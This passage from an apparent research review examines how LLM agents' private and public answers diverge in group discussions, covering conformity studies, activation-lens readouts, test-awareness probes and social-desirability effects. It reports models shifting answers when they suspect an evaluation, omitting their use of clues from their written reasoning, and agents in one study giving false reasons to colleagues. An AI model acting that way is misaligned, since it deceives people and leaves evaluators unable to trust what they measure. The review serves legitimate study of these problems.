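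Huang and colleagues checked two other explanations. Agents might have adopted the false answer only after they spoke, but 87.7% of those with a false answer after a round already had it before. They might also have been summarizing the discussion, since the private question included an instruction to use both their knowledge and what the group had discussed. The researchers therefore reconstructed the private calls, asked agents for the answer they themselves believed, and told them they were free to disagree with the discussion. The agents repeated 86.4% of their false answers and switched to the true one in 9.1% of cases.

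The new wording lowered the share of Gemma-4 agents that ended with the false answer from 69.8% to 54.8%, but Mistral-Small's share stayed at about 66%. When the researchers asked what the group had concluded, 13.7% of the agents that named the false answer gave the true one as their own. Agents could thus distinguish the group's conclusion from their own answer, but most still gave the false answer for both.

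### Why the gaps point in different directions

The three studies differ in so many ways that their results don't conflict directly.

| | Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | YS | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the private answer | A role that favors one decision | An opinion in the instructions | What the model knows |
| Reason to agree in public | A favor or future advantage | Fitting in | None given |
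| What counts as public agreement | A required decision label | Anything short of opposition | Endorsing the claim |
| When agents answer in private | Every turn | Before the discussion | Before the discussion and after every round |

The third row alone could reverse one of the results. If Huang and colleagues had used YS's rule and counted everything short of rejection as conformity, roughly two thirds of all turns would show public conformity, based on the rejection rates above (7.4% and 61.9%). That is more than the 51.6% with a false private answer, so the agents would seem to conform more in public than in private, even though their messages were the same.

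The first row also matters, because in the studies by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues and YS, a model can work out its private answer from the role or opinion in its instructions. Huang and colleagues' ordinary agents had only a name and a trait such as "librarian", which gave them no position on who wrote a novel, so their instructions did less to keep their private answers from changing.

Facts also differ from decisions in what counts as a good reason to change an answer. If several agents insist that Muriel Spark wrote a book, an agent that is unsure has some reason to believe them. A sponsor's support isn't evidence that an employee deserves promotion, though it may be a reason to vote for the promotion. One would therefore expect private answers to change more on factual questions than on decisions.

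Repetition can change a model's factual answers even when no other speaker is present. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six models a repeated wrong answer without attributing it to anybody. The models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked again. This kind of change doesn't require social pressure, and the model has nothing to conceal. Models are probably also more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it is plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models moved readily to answers close to their own and hardly at all to distant ones, and Huang and colleagues chose false answers of the same type as the true ones.

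Agents could adopt the false claim without a majority behind it. When Huang and colleagues paired one ordinary agent with one planted agent, the ordinary agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. On the same questions, ordinary agents in a group of ten with one planted agent did so 39.3% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the models differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer much more often in the pair than in the group (83.3% against 45.9%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so much less often (46.7% against 70.7%).

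The best evidence that the social consequences of disagreeing matter comes from an experiment that varied them while keeping the task the same. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), panels of five agents chose between two job candidates. Each panel's combined notes contained more findings in favor of one candidate than the other. Some agents were told to answer honestly, some got no extra instruction, and some read that the team valued cohesion and that contradicting it would have bad consequences.

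Agents given the cohesion instruction more often stated the majority's choice in public after preferring the other candidate in private. Cases where an agent publicly joined the majority but still disagreed in private occurred mainly under this instruction and with GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning models usually changed their private answers too. Social pressure can therefore make public and private answers differ on a question with a correct answer, but many models usually change their private answers on such questions.

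### Asking for both answers in one reply

Mansuri and colleagues also show that the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask. If an agent preferred the library in its last private answer but publicly chooses the footbridge after seeing that most of the others favor it, Mansuri and colleagues call this withholding. If the agent also chooses the footbridge in private in the same round, they call it internalization as well.

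The researchers asked for the private answer in a separate call that didn't show the agent its upcoming public statement. When one reply had to contain both answers, the private answer had often not yet moved to the majority, so a round that would have counted as internalization with two calls counted only as withholding. The same point in a discussion can therefore look like private acceptance or like compliance, depending on whether the two answers are requested separately or together.

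Mansuri and colleagues preferred separate calls because they thought a model tends to match its private answer to a public one it has just given. But that would make the two answers more alike in joint replies, and they were less alike. Differences in the prompts may explain this. The joint prompt put the private answer first and included a reminder of the agent's previous recommendation, which the separate call in the hiring task left out. Asking for a "private" and a "public" line together may also suggest to the model that the two should differ.

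The choice affects more than a label. In their mathematical model, a team that starts with a wrong majority can recover only if its withholding rate is below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a},$$

where $a$ is the share of withholding that is also internalization. The net correction rate $\gamma$ is the rate at which agents who face disagreement switch from the wrong answer to the right one, minus the rate of the opposite switch. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.2$ and that agents withhold 40% of the time. If joint replies give $a = 0.2$, the limit is 50% and the model predicts that the team can recover. If separate calls give $a = 0.6$, the limit is 25% and it predicts that the team can't. The estimate of $\gamma$ may also change with the method, so real differences could be larger or smaller than in this example.

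### What a confidential prompt can and can't reveal

The same model gives both the public and the private answer, and the promise of confidentiality in the private request can itself shape the reply. YS asked agents what they "TRULY" thought and told them to be completely honest. An agent could read this as a request for its sincere view or as a hint that it should express a doubt. The promise is also only that other agents won't see the answer, so an agent that suspects a test may still tailor its answer to the researcher.

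Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues describe agents' off-the-record replies as a second output to compare with their public ones, and do not claim that these replies are the agents' real beliefs. Huang and colleagues use the word "belief", but define it as the answer an agent gives from its current context. Mansuri and colleagues likewise treat private answers as operational measurements.

Researchers can test how much the promise of confidentiality matters by asking the same private question with no mention of an audience, with the promise, and with a warning that the group will read the reply. In all three cases, they would show the reply to nobody. If the answers change with the description of the audience, the agent is adapting to what it is told about who will read its reply.

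It would also help to know which answer better predicts what the agent does. Suppose the budget agent says in public that the library should get 45% and in private that it should get 60%, and then gets sole control of the town's account. If it transfers 45% to the library, its public answer predicted its behavior better. This is plausible, since an agent may treat a public commitment as binding.

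### Reading a premise that nobody states

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its context, instead of asking it a second question. Ni and Zou (2026) did this in *Silent Dissent* to study agents that gave up a correct answer. At each position in a text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

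A technique called the logit lens applies that matrix to the list at an earlier layer, as though the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first estimates what the remaining layers do on average:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

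Here $h_\ell$ is the list at layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the fixed matrix, "norm" is a rescaling step and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. The result ranks the tokens that the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. While the model works out the answer, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The lens is approximate, and in its basic form it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

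Ni and Zou asked questions with an unstated middle step, which they call the bridge. In "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?", the bridge is Spain and the answer is Madrid. An agent answered once alone, then again after three scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer, such as Rome. As the agent began its second answer, the researchers checked whether the bridge was among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of at least 128,000. They did the same for an unrelated entity, subtracted that result from the bridge's, and averaged the difference over a range of layers. A score of 0 means the bridge appeared no more often than the unrelated entity, and 1 means the bridge always appeared and the unrelated entity never did.

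For each model, the researchers chose the layers and types of question using one set of facts, then registered their hypotheses before testing another set. They predicted that agents that gave in would still represent their original bridge and would also represent the one behind their peers' answer. They also predicted that the Jacobian lens would detect the original bridge better than the logit lens. In a second round of registered tests, they hid the agent's first answer in case the model was reconstructing the bridge from it.

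| Model | Gave in | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In agents that gave in, the original bridge was clearly present in three of the four models when the first answer was visible, and in all four when it was hidden. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 in the main test. These agents also represented the peers' bridge, though only negligibly in Llama, where the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

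The sizes of these scores depend on the measure. When the bridge had to be among the top 10 tokens, the main score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou had also chosen layers where the Jacobian lens outperformed the logit lens on the first set of facts, so the test shows only that this advantage persisted when agents gave in.

Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer and on 89% when it couldn't. Whether an agent's software keeps its earlier answers in context can apparently matter more than what its peers say.

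Ni and Zou report several negative findings. They first tried to read the agent's own answer, a multiple-choice letter, from its activations. To check this method, they had a coordinator tell agents to report a letter other than their own. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Because it couldn't detect a hidden answer even where one existed, they turned to the bridge. A planned extension to questions whose bridge is a person failed its entry criteria, and they never ran it. In free debates, votes based on activations were less accurate in the first round than votes based on what agents said, for all four models. Another registered test compared two kinds of pressure, but Ni and Zou consider its result uninformative because the peers in one condition named the original bridge outright.

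### Why a represented premise is not a belief or a preference

Understanding the question requires working out the bridge, whatever answer the agent then gives. Anyone who understands a question about the country where the Sagrada Familia stands has to think of Spain, even if they then say "Rome" to please the group. The tests with a hidden first answer support this reading because they show that a model can compute the bridge from the question alone. A high score therefore shows that the agent is still working out a step toward the correct answer, but not that it considers that answer correct.

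The results for the peers' bridge support the same conclusion. On average, agents that gave in represented both bridges, even though the two lead to incompatible answers. Ni and Zou also don't claim that agents inferred the peers' premise. Three of the models never gave in on questions about capitals, where the wrong answer determines the country. In the other categories, such as the country of a person's birth city, a wrong answer fits many possible bridges, so the measured representation of the peers' bridge may reflect association rather than inference.

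A low score is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator instructed agents to give a particular wrong answer whatever they believed, the original bridge scored 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models. The agents didn't need to work out the correct answer and apparently didn't try. Nothing had persuaded them, yet their activations looked much like those of the Llama agents that had given in.

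Ni and Zou found somewhat stronger evidence by intervening on the models. They took agents that had given in, pushed their activations toward the original bridge, and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one. It did in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, versus 8% when the push was toward an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, with confidence intervals that touched. The push had no effect on Gemma or Llama. So in the Qwen models, the abandoned premise could still lead back to the abandoned answer. But these tests were exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the best strength for the push after seeing the results.

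Applying the method to preferences would be harder still. A preference ranks one option above another, but a lens that finds "library" in the budget agent's activations shows only that the agent is processing something about the library, which it would also do if it had just rejected the library. A readout of the preference would have to predict which project the agent chooses across differently worded questions. Researchers would then have to show that altering the activations used in the readout changes the agent's choices, and that the altered agent still understands the options.

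## Whether a changed answer is a response to a suspected test

An agent that suspects a test may adjust even its private answers to what it thinks the researcher wants. If its suspicion is constant, this needn't distort a measurement of drift, because the suspicion affects the answers before and after a discussion about equally, and its effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. If suspicion grows during the discussion, its effect doesn't cancel out and can be mistaken for drift.

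An agent may become more suspicious that it is being tested as a discussion goes on. When it is first asked to divide a town's money, it may take the request at face value. It then watches three strangers argue about a library roof for several rounds and is asked the same question in the same words. Each round may also contain a detail that doesn't fit, such as a clock that jumps or a message with the wrong sender. Researchers can avoid repeating the question by asking a copy of the agent and discarding the copy, but the odd discussion stays in the agent's context. Longer discussions could therefore produce both more suspicion and more changed answers, whether or not the suspicion caused the changes.

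### Answers that make a good impression

Socially desirable responding is psychologists' term for the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. In late 2023, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave language models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items appeared in each prompt (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, 2024). Each prompt started a new session, so the model couldn't see items from earlier prompts.

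When the number of items per prompt rose from one to 20, GPT-4's score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Its scores for the four traits that people generally value, such as agreeableness, rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average change was very large, at 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. When the number of items rose from one to ten, the change ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

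The likely reason is that several items together look like a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing such a survey also shifted its answer to a single item about as much as showing it five items without telling it. The comparison between models is weaker evidence. Claude 3 recognized the survey about twice as often as GPT-3.5, but Claude 3 Opus's answers shifted only slightly more than GPT-3.5's (0.62 against 0.48), and Claude 3 Haiku's shifted less (0.29).

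A researcher who asks one question before a discussion and ten afterward could therefore find a large change in agents that never talked to anyone. Zheng and colleagues avoided this error by using the same ten-item questionnaire both times. But their drift score ignores direction, so it can't show whether the agents' answers moved toward the desirable end as the runs went on.

Reversing the wording of every item cut GPT-4's shift by about half, from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) achieved a larger reduction by making models choose between equally desirable statements. They wrote 50 personas with known personality scores and had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer as each persona twice, once with instructions to be honest and once to make a really good impression.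 Each time, the models rated 60 statements separately and also compared them in 30 pairs, indicating on a seven-point scale which statement was more accurate. The statements in a pair differed in desirability by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale.

The instruction to make a good impression shifted scores significantly in all 45 combinations of model and trait when the test used separate ratings, but in only four when it used matched pairs. The pairs recovered the personas' known scores less accurately, though most correlations were still above 0.50.

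These counts may somewhat overstate the reduction, because the paired format produced half as many answers, which makes each estimated shift noisier and so less likely to reach significance. The models were also explicitly told to fake, so the experiment shows how far they can distort their answers in each format, not how much they do so when they only suspect a test.

Matching would help less with the budget question, because a library and a footbridge are already about equally respectable. The agent still has an incentive to appear to have listened to the others, and no choice of projects can remove it.

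### How researchers measure suspicion

The simplest way to measure whether a model suspects a test is to look for signs of suspicion in its written reasoning. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had another model judge the reasoning on a scale from 1 to 7. A remark that a request seems unusual scores 2, while any explicit mention of a test or an artificial scenario scores at least 4, the threshold for counting a model as aware. They told the judge to lean toward counting doubtful cases as aware, whereas Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, told theirs to choose the lower category when in doubt, so rates from the two studies aren't comparable.

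The result also depends on which version of the reasoning the judge reads. Betley and colleagues found signs of awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but in only 2.6% of the summaries. For many commercial models, outside researchers can read only summaries.

Researchers can also ask directly, as Salecha and colleagues did when they had models identify the source of the questions. The answer shows what a model can recognize when asked, but the model may not have considered before then that it was being tested. The question could also create the suspicion it is meant to measure, so it should come after the last preference question and preferably go to a copy of the agent.

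The third kind of measure is a classifier, or probe, that reads a model's activations. Heidari and colleagues built one from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one suggested ordinary use and the other a test. At layer $\ell$, the probe's direction is the average difference

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{use}})-a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})\big),$$

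where $a_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations at the last token of prompt $x$. The researchers then measured how far the activations for a new prompt pointed in this direction. A low score means that the prompt looks like a test to the probe.

They tried the probe on six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At its best layer in each model, the probe scored a randomly chosen message from a real ChatGPT user higher than a randomly chosen prompt from an honesty benchmark more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, the judge found no sign of test awareness in 93.9% to 99.8% of the models' outputs on the benchmark.

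The two measures also disagreed about individual prompts. Their rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 at any layer of any model, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the best result from random directions. But a high correlation was impossible because the models mentioned tests so rarely. If a share $p$ of outputs shows signs of awareness, even a probe that ranked all of those outputs ahead of the rest would have a correlation of only about

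$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

That is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where $p$ was 6.1%, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where $p$ was 0.17%. All the prompts in this comparison also came from the benchmark, so the probe had to separate more test-like tests from less test-like ones. The results show that neither measure can replace the other, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

A probe may also detect something weaker than suspicion of a test. The Olmo models already separated the two kinds of prompt before they had any training as assistants. A model that has only learned to continue text can distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary messages, much as it distinguishes poems from recipes. Detecting this distinction does not show whether the model then adjusts its answers.

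### Telling a model that it is being tested

Researchers can study the effect on answers by telling some models about a test. Betley and colleagues did this with questions such as how many black spots there are on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Half of the prompts swap the two causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. If $p$ is the share of estimates that do so, the bias is

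$$2(p-0.5).$$

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning that about 90% of their estimates helped the good cause.

The researchers then began the prompt with a sentence saying it was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. Almost all the models they tried this on mentioned a test more often, and the bias fell. It almost disappeared for Claude Opus 4.7 and became negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A similar effect halfway through a drift experiment could look like a large change in what a model values.

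Betley and colleagues take the result as evidence that hidden suspicion didn't cause the original bias, since a model that already suspected a test would learn nothing from the note. This is persuasive if the model was certain it was being tested, but a model that thought a test was possible would still learn something. The note might also prompt it to look for a trap and find the bet.

The evaluation note may not have reduced bias only by making the models suspect a test. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, which makes the setting look more like ordinary use, also cut the bias of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by more than half. A plain instruction not to give a biased answer reduced the bias of Opus 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7, so the evaluation note probably did more than remind Opus 4.7 to be fair.

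### Suspicion within a group of agents

In *Value Leakage*, one model answers one user. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) put groups of five agents in a simulated company's chat system and counted suspicions that arose without any note. Four of the agents acted for employees who had to divide up two tasks, and the fifth acted for their manager. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each privately refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because of past harassment, but one of them had to. Their agents had instructions to keep private matters private, while the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons. The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models.

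A first judge flagged 140 of the 350 agents as possibly aware of a test. A closer check of 3,768 sentences from their reasoning found that only 38% treated the situation as artificial. Many of the others accurately described the agent's situation, such as that it was acting for Dan or that incoming messages woke it up. After the check, 90 agents (26%) still counted as suspicious. Another 38 had noticed only that their environment was simulated, mostly because the clock moved forward with each tool call.

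This kind of overcounting could by itself make suspicion seem to grow with interaction. Agents that talk to other AI agents have more reason to write about AI agents, and a careless judge would count those remarks as awareness of a test.

Suspicion varied greatly between models, occurring in 74% of the agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 68% of those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and at most 18% of those on any other model. Every agent in a run used the same model, but the chair's agent became suspicious in 26 of the 70 runs and the manager's in only 11. The chair's agent may have noticed more because of its part in the discussion, but the two agents also had different instructions. Taraz and colleagues counted an agent as suspicious if a single sentence anywhere in the run qualified, so their totals don't show whether suspicion increased from one round to the next.

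Alice's and Carol's agents often gave false or misleading reasons for avoiding the task with Bob. Of the agents that suspected a test, 83% did so (34 of 41), compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness (66 of 89). Most of this small gap reflects the mix of models, because 31 of the 41 suspicious agents were DeepSeek models, which misled others about equally often whether or not they suspected a test. Taraz and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a large effect but not a modest one. If each agent counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 23 percentage points, so a substantial effect is still possible.

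This doesn't contradict the result of the evaluation note. A suspicious agent adjusts to what it thinks the test is about, and here the tester's wishes were unclear. One agent reasoned that the test probably wanted it to keep the reason about Bob out of the public channel. An agent that believed this might be more willing to invent a different reason, while one that thought the test was about honesty might be less willing. These opposite responses could cancel out when averaged.

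### A two-by-two experiment

Researchers can find out how much of a change depends on signs of a test by varying those signs and the discussion independently. Suppose some budget agents discuss the question and others don't, and half of each group reads a note saying the task is a test. The invented figures in the table are average movements toward the footbridge on a seven-point scale.

| | With discussion | Without discussion | Effect of discussion |
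|---|---|---|---|
| With test cue | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Without test cue | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The discussion moves agents by 0.9 points when they have read the cue and by 0.4 when they haven't, so 0.5 points of its effect depend on the cue. The full change of 1.2 points is the sum of 0.1 that occurs with neither discussion nor cue, 0.2 that the cue adds alone, 0.4 that the discussion adds alone, and 0.5 that appears only when the two occur together.

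It is tempting to call the 0.4 a change that has nothing to do with being tested. But leaving out the cue doesn't remove suspicion, and the discussion may create it. Suppose that nobody suspects a test without either a discussion or a cue, that everyone who reads the cue does, and that suspicion has the same effect whatever its source. If a share $q$ of the agents in the discussion without a cue become suspicious on their own, then

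$$0.5 = 1.2q + (1-q)u,$$

where $u$ is the average change among the agents that don't suspect anything. If $q$ is 26%, the share that Taraz and colleagues found across all agents, $u$ is about 0.25. The effect of discussion on unsuspecting agents is then about 0.15 points (0.25 − 0.1), not 0.4. If $q$ is 36%, the effect is roughly zero. Agents with the two DeepSeek models exceeded that level by a wide margin with no cue at all.

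Suspicion can also hide a change. If agents thought the researcher wanted them not to change their answers, their answers would stay near 60%, and the 0.4 would be too low.

The calculation also requires researchers to assign runs to the four conditions at random and to use a cue that doesn't hint at an answer or change the task. A neutral note of the same length would help rule out an effect of merely adding text. The arithmetic assumes that effects add rather than multiply. In this example, the discussion multiplies the change by four with the cue and by five without it, so comparing ratios would suggest that the cue slightly weakens the discussion's effect.

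The 0.5 is also harder to estimate than the separate effects, because it combines the random error of four averages instead of two. If runs vary equally in every condition, detecting it as reliably as a simple effect of the same size would take twice as many runs per condition.

### Why silence doesn't show that an agent is unaware

Dropping every agent that mentions a test solves the problem only if suspicious agents usually say so, and there is evidence that models often use information without mentioning it in their reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a person's preferences, such as whether the person was liberal or conservative. The clue was either a summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer followed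 the person's preference, a judge checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to adapt to it.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool, even though the text was the same. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably narrow the gap between the two channels.

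Similarly, agents in a discussion usually have to infer a test from messages and tool results that never mention one. If models handle those clues as they handle clues about a user's preferences, suspicion of a test will often affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Gema and colleagues didn't plant clues about a test, so this is an argument by analogy.

Excluding agents that say they suspect a test can also create a bias. Gema and colleagues excluded such cases and lost 2.7% of the transcripts in which the clue came from the user, but 0.9% of those in which it came from a tool. These exclusions were too few to affect their results much. With DeepSeek agents, a similar rule could remove most of the discussion group and few of the controls. The remaining discussion agents would then differ from the controls in more than having had a discussion, because the rule would have kept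 only those that didn't suspect a test or didn't say so.

### What else changes when researchers alter activations

A more direct approach is to change the model's internal representation of being tested while leaving the prompt alone. Heidari and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of their probe's direction to the model's activations as it wrote. Pushing toward "test" raised the judge's awareness score, which runs from 0 to 3, by as much as 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, and by about 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Pushing the other way didn't reliably lower the score, mainly because it was already close to zero.

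Heidari and colleagues scored only signs of awareness, so this result shows that the direction affects whether models talk about tests but leaves open whether models answer differently when they suspect one. They do cite work by Hua and colleagues (2025) in which altering a model's activations made it behave more as it does in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

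An intervention on activations can easily change more than a model's suspicion that it is being tested. At some strengths, it made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Less obvious side effects are also possible, because the direction comes from prompts that contrast a real user with an AI evaluator and may also encode how expert or formal the reader is.

Suppose researchers push the budget agent away from "test" after a discussion, and its answer returns from 45% to 60%. The agent may have stopped trying to please an evaluator, or it may have stopped paying attention to the discussion. To tell these apart, the researchers could ask the altered agent what the others had argued, and check that its answers to unrelated questions haven't changed. They could also push equally hard in random directions. If the answer also returns to 60% then, the result has little to do with tests.

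### Context-dependent answers as a stable preference

Suppose the budget agent reliably gives the library 60% when it thinks the request is real and 45% when it suspects a test. Someone could describe the agent as having one constant preference, to make a good impression on evaluators, and changing its answer only when its belief about the situation changes. In Strohmaier and Messerli's terms, the preference for 45% would be derived, and the basic preference would be the same before and after the discussion.

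The evidence partly supports this description. The shift that Salecha and colleagues found persisted under paraphrasing, reordering and different temperatures, and GPT-4's answers to related items remained consistent with one another. Answers that depend on context can therefore be very consistent, so consistency doesn't prove that a model would give the same answers outside a test.

Any change can be described as a stable preference if the rule describing it includes enough context. For example, "gives 60% before this discussion and 45% after it" is a fixed rule. Such a rule explains the change only if it also predicts new cases. An agent with a stable preference for impressing evaluators should switch to 45% whenever it sees convincing signs of a test, even without a discussion, and switch back when those signs are gone. It should also adapt its answers to other questions in a similar way.

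Even then, it isn't obvious which answer to call the agent's preference about the library. The answer it gives when it believes the money is real is more useful for predicting how it will spend real money. But the agent may also mistake a real transfer for part of a test.

### Findings that would favor each explanation

Reversing the other agents' arguments is a good test of whether those arguments had any influence, but it doesn't separate a change of preference from a response to a suspected test. An agent trying to look like a good listener will also move toward the library when the others argue for it. Varying what the agent thinks the researchers hope to see is more informative. Some agents could read that the researchers value independent judgment and others that they value compromise, with the discussion kept the same.

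| Comparison after the same discussion | If a preference has changed | If the agent is trying to please an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers value independence, not compromise | Similar shift | Smaller or no shift |
| Stronger signs of a test | Similar shift | Shift grows or shrinks, depending on what the agent thinks the test rewards |
| The choice is part of a long, routine job | Shift remains | Shift mostly disappears |
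| Test cue but no discussion | Little shift | A shift if the agent can guess the desired answer |

The second column describes an agent whose answers depend only on its preference, and the third an agent whose answers depend only on the suspected evaluator. Real results may fall in between. A discussion might reduce the budget agent's preferred share for the library from 60% to 52%, while the wish to seem open-minded lowers its stated answer further, to 45%. When researchers say they value independence, the shift would then shrink from 15 points to 8 rather than disappear.

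The comparison with a routine job is probably the hardest to fake, but an agent may give less thought to one of hundreds of ordinary transfers than to a direct question. If the shift disappears in the routine job, the agent may have been performing for an evaluator earlier, or it may have acted out of habit without drawing on the discussion. A neutral reminder of the discussion during the same job would help to distinguish the two.

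## Whether a change outlasts the conversation

Suppose the budget agent's preferred share for the library really has fallen from 60% to 45%, and the town asks it again the next day. Its answer depends on what remains of the discussion. The discussion may still be in the agent's context, or the software may have opened a new context and copied in a note from the agent's memory, such as "We agreed that the footbridge is urgent." Or a developer may have trained the model on the discussion, which changes its weights.

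A researcher can remove these one at a time to find out which one preserves the change. The table shows the share the agent would give the library if only one preserved the change.

| What carries the change | Nothing removed | Context cleared | Context and memory cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Stored memory | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| Weights | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Clearing an agent's memory removes its other notes too, so a useful second test is to give the note to an otherwise identical agent that never took part in the discussion. If the note causes the change, that agent should also answer 45%. To test for a change in the weights, the researcher questions the trained model in a fresh context and compares its answers with those of a copy trained on other material.

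### Text that stays in the context

In many discussion experiments, researchers question agents while the discussion is still in the agents' context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. A model first stated its position on a question, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and chose an action that implied a position, such as which utensils to buy. It then did an activity that filled its context with text. Finally, with that text still in context, it faced the same question and choice again.

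Two of the four activities involved another agent. In debates, two models argued opposite sides, and in persuasion, one model tried to convince the other over ten rounds. In the other two, a model worked alone, either reading up to 80,000 words of political writing or researching a topic on the web. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts.

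| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
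| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Answers changed more after debate and persuasion than they did in models working alone, but the questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having another agent present. The models working alone answered political survey questions, while the others answered moral dilemmas and safety questions. The researchers chose safety questions on which one model complied and the other refused, and answers to such borderline requests may be unstable anyway.

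The main results also include any changes that would occur if a model were simply asked again. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions after research, so it probably rarely changes its political answers at random. But 9.9% of its actions changed in the same condition, which suggests that the action measure is noisier or that research affects actions separately. During persuasion, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing in later ones. A short experiment that recorded only actions could therefore underestimate the eventual change.

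Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text mattered. When Grok 4 read conservative texts, 90% of its answers on ten topics shifted. The same share shifted after the researchers masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic, so they conclude that the broader framing drives the shift. But 90% also shifted when Grok read only those 200 sentences. Either part of the text was apparently enough to shift the answers, unless Grok's answers to these questions change easily whatever it reads.

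All these measurements took place immediately after the activity. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) describes a somewhat stricter test, which inserts eight unrelated questions and answers between the persuasion and the final question. This can show whether a change lasts after the conversation moves to other subjects, but not whether it would last without the persuasive text, which is still in the context.

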